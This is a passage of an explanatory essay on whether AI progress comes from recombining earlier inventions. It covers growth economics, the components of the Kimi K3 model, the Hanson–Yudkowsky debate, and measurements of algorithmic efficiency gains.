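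Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, reasonably asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip's transistor count adds 2,000 transistors if it starts with 2,000, but two billion if it starts with two billion. If productivity meant transistors added per researcher, it would have soared. But the argument from accumulating inventions is that percentage growth will speed up, and chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep it from falling.

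The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues use growth as a measure of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the two by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, but the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, fell. Fort and colleagues also found that firms whose patents grew faster raised their labour productivity faster, and that this link stayed fairly steady. This is evidence against the reply that firms may simply be patenting more trivial things.

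*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests how growth could disappoint even if ideas stay plentiful. In American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, the returns to research rose sharply, but rivals seem to have made innovations obsolete sooner. A firm can keep finding good ideas and still gain little from each if a competitor overtakes it within a year.

The dispute affects what to expect from AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article in a think-tank newsletter, observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, faster growth requires more or better researchers, which AI might provide. If Fort and colleagues are right, the bottleneck comes after the idea, and adding many AI researchers would do less to remove it.

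Neither side measures combinations, but *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) does so for anti-allergic drugs, whose molecules chemists can divide into standard building blocks called functional groups. Of the new drugs patented between 1990 and 2010, 79% recombined groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new one. Drugs with new groups became rarer over time, which fits the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but they were also more valuable, judging by stock-market reactions and later citations. In Teng's model, recombination sustains growth as new ingredients run short, without causing an explosion. If recombination is removed, growth falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

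### Whether AI lifts the limit

AI could relax Weitzman's limit by making tests cheaper or by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, focus on prediction, which they expect to help in fields with huge numbers of possibilities, such as genomics and materials science. They doubt that prediction can keep up with the growing number of combinations forever. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office sorts technologies into more than 150,000 subclasses. No computer could go through all those combinations.

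A computer doesn't have to try every possible circuit to find a useful one. Arthur and Polak's program found its adder after trying only a tiny fraction of them, because it could build on useful intermediate circuits. So the size of the search space proves little on its own. It matters more whether partial successes show up along the way and how easily someone can check them.

In the earlier example, if AI cut the cost of a test from $1 million to $100, the same $21 trillion would pay for 210 billion tests a year, more than enough for all 153 million pairs. But testing those pairs would yield about 1.5 million new ideas, which would make more than a trillion new pairs, and the budget would cover only about a sixth of them. A ten-thousandfold fall in costs would therefore allow one more complete round of testing before the budget again became the limit. The stock of ideas would still grow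 almost ninetyfold in that round, so an explosion could be enormous even if it soon ran into a limit.

In Weitzman's equation, a single improvement of this kind raises c, and growth settles at a higher but steady rate. Growth keeps accelerating only if c keeps rising, which is why AI's ability to keep improving itself matters so much in growth models where AI automates research.

Easier checking also helps some fields more than others. Teng notes that drug companies already screen up to millions of molecules during discovery, and only a few survive. Those few must then go through pre-clinical development, clinical trials and regulatory review. A better way to pick molecules would mean fewer wasted trials, but each trial would still take time.

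### Which combinations people choose

AI may also change which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. In the model, distant combinations fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI performs some of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next innovator displaces it.

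As AI takes over more research tasks, firms at first choose more distant combinations, because AI has made these relatively easier. Later they may return to incremental ones. A distant combination opens up new opportunities that attract rivals, and with AI the rivals succeed sooner. The pioneer then loses its monopoly faster, which makes distant combinations a worse investment. In the main simulation, firms start returning to incremental combinations when AI does about 80% of research tasks. With other settings, they do so at about 25%, and the growth of knowledge starts to slow at around 70%. Until then, more frequent innovations make up for their smaller size.

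Bazzichi and colleagues chose these settings to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages aren't forecasts. In their model, more automation can make firms less adventurous only if distant innovations open more opportunities for followers than nearby ones do. The mechanism also works through profit, which may matter much less to a university scientist than to a firm. Two models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, reverse the order, with AI of modest ability encouraging incremental research and only very capable AI encouraging novelty.

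Since the models disagree, evidence from working scientists is more useful. Bazzichi and colleagues report two studies whose findings seem to conflict. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. The difference in output doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's productivity, since scientists who take up new tools early may have been more productive anyway. The narrowing is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were opening up ever more distant combinations. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards subjects that many others already study.

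Ghafouri's *The Variance Paradox* (2025) suggests that such narrowing could be temporary. If AI describes every field in the same standard terms, people may find it easier to carry ideas between fields, provided they select and rework its output instead of just accepting it. The paper is a proposal for research and has no data of its own.

Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. After its introduction, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Here AI drew attention to neglected subjects. The two findings are compatible because AlphaFold2 supplied the missing structures, without which those proteins had been hard to study. An AI tool that needs plentiful data about a subject before it can help would tend to draw attention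 away from neglected subjects.

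## How AI systems have been assembled from earlier inventions

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good system for checking the first premise, that new AI inventions are mostly combinations of older ones. Moonshot has described many of the model's parts, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company published the weights, the numbers set during training, in November. The model is also close to the best, with a score of 55 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in October, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Developers who publish weights say less about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open-weight releases included the data recipe that the formal definition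 of open source requires.

### One agent, part by part

The oldest part is the *neural network*, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described such units in 1943. Training a network with many layers requires working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In 2012 Hinton and two students combined backpropagation with a type of network from the 1980s, over a million labelled photographs and two graphics chips designed for video games. They won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. This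 let them train networks more than a hundred layers deep.

*Attention* came from machine translation. Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-size list of numbers, so they translated long sentences poorly. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio designed a network that calculated, before producing each new word, how much weight to give each part of the original sentence. The network still processed words one at a time. In 2017 eight researchers at Google removed that step-by-step processing and used attention alone to connect the words. Their design, the *transformer*, also used residual connections. Its main practical advantage was that chips could process all the words of a training text at the same time.

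Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Kimi K3, the model underneath K3.1 Pro, avoids much of this work. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three out of four of its attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process the text. The networks that the transformer displaced worked in a similar way, so Moonshot has revived part of an older design. The method's name, Kimi Delta Attention, refers to an error-correcting rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. K3 also applies attention, invented in 2014, to residual connections, invented in 2015. The resulting "Attention Residuals" let each layer select which earlier layers to draw on.

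Two more of K3's components came through a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V2 model combined a memory-saving form of attention with *expert routing*, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). In expert routing, a small part of the network selects which of many sub-networks, or experts, process each piece of text, so most of the model stays idle. The basic idea of expert routing dates from 1991. DeepSeek's V3 scaled up the same parts, and Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists versions of both. According to the report, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers, under 4%, are active for any given piece of text.

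*Large-scale pretraining* gives the network its broad knowledge. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a model trained this way could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks after a few examples. Pretraining needed the transformer, fast chips and large amounts of text from the web. It also needed a way to cut text into pieces, and the usual one adapts a file-compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, learned from 15.5 trillion such pieces, according to *Kimi K2* (Bai and colleagues, 2025).

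A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of a helpful answer. *Training on human feedback* makes helpful answers more likely. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which they preferred. A second network learned to predict these preferences, using a formula from the early 1950s for turning comparisons into scores. *Reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then trained the system to behave in ways the second network scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. When OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

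A computer can judge answers in mathematics and programming. In *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained this way in 2025 without any worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a hard American mathematics contest, and its reasoning became much longer as it trained. The method depends heavily on pretraining. A model that solves one problem in a hundred will succeed about ten times in a thousand attempts, and training can build on those ten. A network with random weights will practically never produce a correct proof, so training has no successes to build on. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more of this later training, run jointly across hundreds of domains. It scored 61.2% on an internal company test of long programming tasks, compared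 with 55.95% for K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

*Tool use* turns the model into an agent. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. This gave the model up-to-date information, exact calculation and the ability to change things outside the conversation. It also let the model use search engines, compilers and spreadsheets, which had been developed over decades without AI in mind. A model that reasons well doesn't automatically use tools well. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), developers gave the same introductory agent training to a rival model and to one of their own that had learned to reason but had seen no tool-use data. Their own model did substantially worse on most agent tests. Adding examples of tool use to its pretraining closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning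 became more stable and reached higher performance.

The newest part is the *team of agents*. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a main agent splits a task into sub-problems that other agents work on at the same time. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version in which reinforcement learning trains the main agent to direct up to 300 others over up to 4,000 steps. Teams mostly add speed and breadth. K3, for example, used more than twenty subagents to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. Teams also depend on tool use, because a main agent hands work to a subagent much as it hands a query to a search engine.

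Every part of this agent clearly builds on earlier inventions, as the first premise predicts, but those inventions don't fully explain it. The larger of the two transformers in the 2017 paper had 213 million adjustable numbers, and K3 has about 13,000 times as many. That growth required chips, electricity and data, which someone had to pay for and which more inventions would not have supplied. A history of one successful system also leaves out the combinations of inventions that failed.

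### Recombination in AI papers

A broader test is to look at what AI researchers publish. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) is a database of recombinations found in the abstracts of AI papers. It includes "blends", in which researchers join several methods into one, and "inspirations", in which an idea from one area suggests a solution in another. In one inspiration, roboticists treated the edges of unexplored territory as sheep and the robots as sheepdogs. To build the database, two annotators with science doctorates labelled 580 abstracts, and an expert checked their work. Sternlicht and Hope then trained a small language model on these labels and used it to search papers from 2019 to 2024.

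The search found 28,164 recombinations, about two thirds of which were blends. Only 9.6% of the blends crossed disciplines, compared with 54.1% of the inspirations. So AI researchers take inspiration from zoology and cognitive science, but the working methods they combine usually come from their own field. The argument from accumulation therefore probably depends more on the stock of AI methods than on humanity's whole stock of inventions.

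Another language model checked a sample of 2,000 entries and found errors in about one in five, though most were minor. A more serious limitation is that the database can't show how common recombination is. Of the 580 hand-labelled abstracts, 311 described no recombination, even though Sternlicht and Hope had picked abstracts with words such as "combine" and "inspired". This is weak evidence against the first premise, because they counted only recombinations explicitly presented as central to a paper. A paper about a better way to train transformers relies on dozens of earlier inventions, but its abstract needn't describe it as a combination of them. The database also omits unpublished attempts, so it can't be used to calculate the success rate α that the TAP equation depends on.

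Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) measured the growth of AI research in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*. They extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers posted between 1992 and 2020, and linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. This produced 17.9 million links, fewer than 1% of the about 2.1 billion possible pairs. Many of the links mean little, because the most connected concepts include "real world" and "experimental result".

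The number of papers per month was doubling roughly every 23 months. That is very fast, but a constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. If combinations were driving an explosion like the one in the TAP equation, the doubling time should eventually shrink. Paper counts also reflect how many people work in a field, not just how much they discover. These figures are now dated, and the CHIMERA database can't extend them because it counts stated recombinations instead of papers or shared mentions.

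Over the years, a smaller share of concepts in the network accounted for a larger share of the links. Krenn and colleagues suggest that a few methods, such as deep learning, had come to dominate, though more consistent vocabulary might also explain this trend. If researchers try each of a hundred new ideas only with five dominant methods, they make 500 combinations, whereas pairing the ideas with each other would make 4,950. With a fixed set of dominant methods, the number of combinations tried grows in proportion to the number of ideas, not to its square.

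### Many small innovations or a few deep ones

Combining earlier inventions again and again could produce ever better programs without producing general intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length online in 2008, and much of the discussion is still organised around their disagreement.

Hanson thinks most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful in a limited setting. On this view, a mind is capable largely because it has a lot of knowledge and many specialised skills, which take time to build up. Human-level AI would then result from a large number of contributions by many organisations, and no single discovery would put one team far ahead.

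Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights into how thinking works to matter much more. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only people have built cities and visited the Moon. He took this as a hint of a threshold in general intelligence, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which quotes the passage, has a good reply. Evolution selected for reproductive success, and only sometimes for intelligence, so a sudden improvement may mean natural selection had begun to favour intelligence more strongly, not that brains had crossed a threshold.

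Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, thinks progress will be continuous but fast. He argues that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI that is already changing the economy. He expects AI that can raise economic growth to 50% a year to come before AI that can raise it to 100%, probably by years. Small steps can still add up to a dramatic change, as they do when a child learns to read.

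The main disagreement is over how well a system works with a part missing. If each part of a hundred-part machine adds 1% of its usefulness, a machine with ninety of them is 90% as useful as the complete one, and progress looks smooth even though each part either works or doesn't. If the machine does nothing until every part is in place, adding the hundredth part takes it from useless to fully useful. Hanson and Christiano expect AI to be closer to the smooth case than Yudkowsky does.

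The recent history of AI agents mostly supports the smooth case. The AliceAI model without tool-use data was a poor agent, but it did function, and adding the data improved it. The transformer came three years after attention, and attention had already helped the older translation networks. Open models also follow closely behind. Mozilla estimates that they trail closed ones by about four months, which would be surprising if the leaders' advantage came from one deep secret. (It is weaker evidence than it looks, because followers can learn from the leaders' outputs.)

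Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky's side. Today's general models acquired a large part of what Hanson calls knowledge in a single training run, through the fairly simple procedure of predicting text. Nobody assembled them from thousands of separately built skills. Their development combined a handful of important ideas, many smaller refinements and an enormous increase in scale, which fits neither man's picture very well. Smooth progress so far also doesn't rule out a threshold ahead.

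### General ability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that general intelligence could take the form of a growing collection of AI services rather than a single machine. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would help to develop new services. Once the collection could produce a service for almost any task that people wanted done, it would have general capability, even if no system in it had general goals or understood the whole. This is close to the purest form of the argument from accumulation, because human-level ability arrives when the collection is complete enough.

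Large general-purpose models changed the economics of automation, so progress that would have come one service at a time can come in a large jump. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers want to automate a thousand tasks. If training a separate system for each task costs $1 billion, they will start with the most profitable ones, and $100 billion will automate a hundred of them. If instead a general model costs $100 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $10 million, the first $100 billion automates nothing, but the next $10 billion automates all thousand tasks.

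In practice the lump has been less sudden than in the example, because developers released a series of general models, each able to do more than the last. Parts of Drexler's picture fit the present well. K3.1 Pro relies on outside tools, and a team of subagents divides a job much as a set of services would. But those subagents may all run on one model and so share an origin, which a reader of the 2019 report would hardly have expected. The few companies that can afford to train the largest models also matter more than they would in a market of small specialised systems.

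*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* summarises Drexler's recent writing as arguing that AI could transform the world without agents that have goals, and that progress often bypasses apparent bottlenecks. He doesn't claim that such agents are impossible. The essay is very sympathetic to him, but it lists topics he says little about, including the cases where people want agents and the trend towards very large models. Those omissions matter because companies are selling agents built on very large models.

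### Why combining is harder than finding

*AI-GAs* (2019), a paper by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, divides the usual approach to general AI into two phases. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and then put them together. Almost all the effort goes into the first phase, because a new building block makes a publishable paper. Clune expected the second phase to be far harder. Building blocks interact, so one that helps on its own can do harm when combined with another, and when the whole system fails, it is difficult to tell which one is responsible. Choosing which of just 50 building blocks to include would allow about a million billion designs, even before choosing their settings.

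Moonshot had to solve new problems when it combined earlier inventions in its models. For Kimi K2, the company wanted to use Muon, an efficient method for adjusting weights that Keller Jordan and collaborators had introduced in 2024, but training at that scale became unstable. Bai and colleagues had to invent a correction before the combination worked. In K3, the new form of attention didn't fit the usual way of reusing earlier calculations, so Moonshot wrote a new implementation. K3 also has 896 experts, and deciding which expert handles what became a major problem, so the company developed another method for that. Moonshot AI warns that K3 can also become very unstable if the surrounding software fails to return its earlier reasoning to it.

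So combining inventions often requires new ones to make the parts work together. This supports the cautious version of the TAP equation, in which each extra component lowers the chance of success.

Yet people did assemble K3 by hand, within a few years of the parts appearing. This was possible partly because training does much of the combining. Backpropagation adjusts all the layers together, so designers don't have to specify how each should respond to the others. Researchers have also made some progress in combining the later stages of training. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), they first trained a small model on examples of agents at work and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat the strongest earlier models of its size. They describe this as initial evidence that the two stages can be designed to work together. Clune's solution was to let algorithms search for the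 designs, the learning methods and the training tasks, which raises the question of AI that makes AI.

### From carriages to aeroplanes

Another objection is that technology advances in leaps. Training improves a neural network through small changes, each of which slightly reduces the error. Engineers couldn't turn a carriage into an aeroplane this way, because adding only some of an aeroplane's parts would make the carriage worse. By analogy, they could improve language models for decades without reaching human-level AI, if that requires a different kind of machine.

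The history is right, but the aeroplane was still a recombination. Instead of starting from the carriage, the Wright brothers combined what earlier experimenters had learned from gliders with a light petrol engine, propellers and their own wind-tunnel measurements. The objection therefore casts doubt on the narrower forecast that improving today's best systems will be enough, but not on the first premise. The missing piece could come from a line of research that few people now take seriously. Neural networks were themselves out of favour for long periods, and Kimi Delta Attention revives a way of reading text that the transformer had replaced.

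A radically new design also doesn't have to bring a sudden jump in performance. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns, which worked completely differently from crossbows but were worse weapons at first and overtook them gradually. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage than a crossbow, but it was slower and much less accurate. Powered flight arrived more abruptly, which the essay attributes to how few people were working on it and how few useful stages there are between not flying and flying. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a threshold, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out.

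AI in 2026 attracts far more effort than aviation did in 1903, so a neglected shortcut is less likely. A physical threshold like the one for nuclear chain reactions is harder to rule out, because although nobody knows of one for intelligence, no theory of intelligence is good enough to show that none exists.

### Whether human-like AI is computationally intractable

The most radical objection is that no amount of combining inventions can work, because the problem is too hard for any computer. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They object to the practical project of producing human-like AI by learning from data, but they don't deny that thinking is a form of computation, so such AI remains possible in principle.

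They grant an imaginary engineer ideal conditions. She can draw as many flawless examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method. She has to find a reasonably short program that behaves as people do more often than chance would, by a margin that isn't negligible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a source of examples about which one of two things is true. Either some short program fits the examples perfectly, or no short program beats guessing.
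2. Telling which is true is known to be *NP-hard*. That makes it at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but for which nobody knows a fast general method.
3. Suppose the engineer had a fast method that always found a program better than chance when a good one existed. She could run it on the source and test the result on fresh examples.
4. If the program beat chance, a perfect one must exist. If it didn't, none does. She would have solved the hard problem quickly.

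Almost all computer scientists believe no such fast solution exists, so the engineer's method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues add that if the task is intractable under ideal conditions, it is no easier with messy data. They call the AI systems that people build in the meantime "decoys".

The weak point is the third step, which requires the method to succeed on every source of examples that some short program could fit, including ones with no pattern that any practical method could find. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured source. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a reply the same year, and added that a proof would have to define what makes behaviour human-like and account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others. Such theorems can mean little in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved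 that training a network with just three units is NP-hard in general. Engineers can now train networks with trillions of adjustable numbers because they don't need a method that works on the worst possible data.

Van Rooij and colleagues can fairly answer that optimists are relying on a hope, because nobody has identified the structure in human behaviour that would make it learnable. But the absence of a proof that something is feasible doesn't make it infeasible. Pretrained models also provide direct evidence, since they predict people's writing, which is a form of human behaviour, far better than chance. Success on ordinary text doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, but it does show that the worst case is a poor guide to the case people care about.

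The theorem also concerns behaving *like* people, while AGI as defined here requires doing cognitive tasks as well as they do. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. In 2026 Kimi K3 designed a small chip and verified it in simulation during a 48-hour run. It also reproduced an astrophysics result in about two hours, which would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Other systems helped produce the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported. It may be fair to call these systems decoys when judging them as theories of the human mind, but that doesn't limit the work they can do.

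## Whether the gains from AI inventions multiply

Kimi K3 contains dozens of inventions, but counting them doesn't show how much each improved the model, or whether their benefits multiply when combined. AI researchers usually measure an invention's benefit as its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

Suppose it costs $60 million to train a model to a certain standard. Invention A halves the compute, a gain of 2, so the cost falls to $30 million. Invention B, used without A, cuts the compute to a third, a gain of 3, so the cost falls to $20 million. If the gains multiply, using both gives a gain of 6 and a cost of $10 million. If the two inventions partly remove the same waste, the cost might fall only to $15 million, a gain of 4. The difference grows quickly with more inventions. If the gains multiply, ten inventions that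 each halve the compute would make training 1,024 times cheaper.

### The estimate of 22,000

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size, the amount of text it learned from and its publication date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023.

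Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Compute budgets also grew about a millionfold over the same years, and they estimate that this growth explains 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

They also checked whether progress was speeding up, as the argument from accumulation predicts. They split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the pace before and after each split. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was large only for 2017. They don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data are too sparse to rule out a mild one.

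New methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so it is hard to tell from records of finished models which inventions produced the gains. Experimenters can find out by removing inventions from a model and measuring how its performance changes.

### Taking the inventions out

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million adjustable numbers, nearly 800,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, often an older one, and trained the model again. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a *loss* of 5.3 on text it had not seen in training. Loss falls as the model gives more probability to the piece of text that comes next, and a model with a loss of 5.3 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 200 equally likely pieces.

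Every gain was below 2. The largest, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps signals within a steady range to an earlier point in each layer. A newer method of adjusting the weights gave 1.67, a newer way of marking word order 1.44, and a newer formula inside the units 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of those adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

Then they changed several components together. Reverting four of them produced something close to an early transformer. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the early one, but it was only 1.33 times.

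They also compared the modern transformer with a *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer processes all the pieces of a training text at once. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching designs, gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

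Gundlach and colleagues suggest a reason. If a mechanic puts a Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than the original Model T did because the parts don't suit each other, so that test would overstate the modern engine's contribution. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the figures from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9, but both still fall short of the predictions.

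In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) also found a shortfall when they combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain, which would multiply to about 44-fold. The gain measured jointly was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. But they found little interaction between text and design in the test scores, so some of the shortfall may come from converting noisy scores into compute.

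### Gains that grow with the budget

A gain of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Including other researchers' estimates for expert routing, better text and better ways of splitting text into pieces raises it to about 76. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest comes from *scale-dependent* inventions, whose gains change with the amount of compute.

The gain from a better search method can grow with the amount of data, even if nobody improves the method. Finding a name in a phone book of 1,000 names takes up to 1,000 looks when reading from the first page, but only about ten when repeatedly halving the part left to search, which is 100 times fewer. With a million names, halving takes about 20 looks, which is 50,000 times fewer than the million that reading from the first page could take.

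To look for such effects, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove that part. The rest followed a simple rule:

remaining loss = A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and α shows how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so most of the increase came from the switch from LSTMs, and improvements made since 2017 barely changed it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

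The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The older rule wastes more compute as compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using a published formula, assuming developers had followed the older rule.

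They then extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. The total gain came to 3,360. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each change a share:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
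| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,300. The logarithm of 1,300 is 3.11, which is 88% of 3.53.

That percentage is easy to misread, because the other improvements are still worth having. Without them, the total would be about 1,300 instead of 3,360. But without the two large changes, it would be 2.6, or only about 9% a year over eleven years. That is much less than one would expect if a growing stock of inventions steadily multiplied everyone's efficiency.

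### Why the pace depends on the comparison

A company could train the same transformer with expert routing every year, on an ever larger budget, without inventing anything. Two correct measurements of the transformer's efficiency would then give different growth rates. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency would rise by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Compared with a transformer without expert routing, it would always be twice as efficient, so the growth would be zero.

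A rising efficiency curve therefore doesn't prove that people are still inventing things. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), based on an earlier version of the experiments, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, almost entirely from replacing the LSTM.

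### How far to trust the result

The 3,360 figure is uncertain, partly because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve more than 100,000-fold beyond their data. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve still had to match a measured loss. Researchers have also put far more effort into finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

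The finding that the gains are concentrated in two changes looks more robust. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the first version of the results, which had a total of 6,930, with 2,700 from scale-dependent changes. The revision halved the total, but the share from scale-dependent changes, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell only from 89% to 88%.

The results also explain less of the earlier estimate than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 3,360 with 22,000 and put the remaining gap at a factor of 6.5. But their figure covers eleven years, while the 22,000 covers only nine. At one halving every eight months, eleven years would give more than 90,000, so the gap is closer to 28. Better training text could explain part of it, since Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with data. The older estimate may also be too high. Parker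 Whitfill has argued that a bias in the historical records, where larger budgets and better methods tend to go together, could have inflated it about tenfold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large budgets but rightly points out that researchers may have developed methods that suit them because budgets were growing. With flat budgets, researchers might have looked for, and found, methods that work well at small scale. Experiments on the inventions people made can't rule this out, so it would be wrong to conclude that progress would almost have stopped without more compute.

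### Reasoning training and agents

The experiments cover only pretraining methods known by 2023. They leave out the software that turns models into agents, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has driven much of the progress since then.

Estimates that include later training are higher and much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. These figures count better data as well as better methods, and can also count *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that one early distilled model kept 97% of the original's abilities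 using 3% of its training compute. Because the larger model has to be trained first, distillation helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead.

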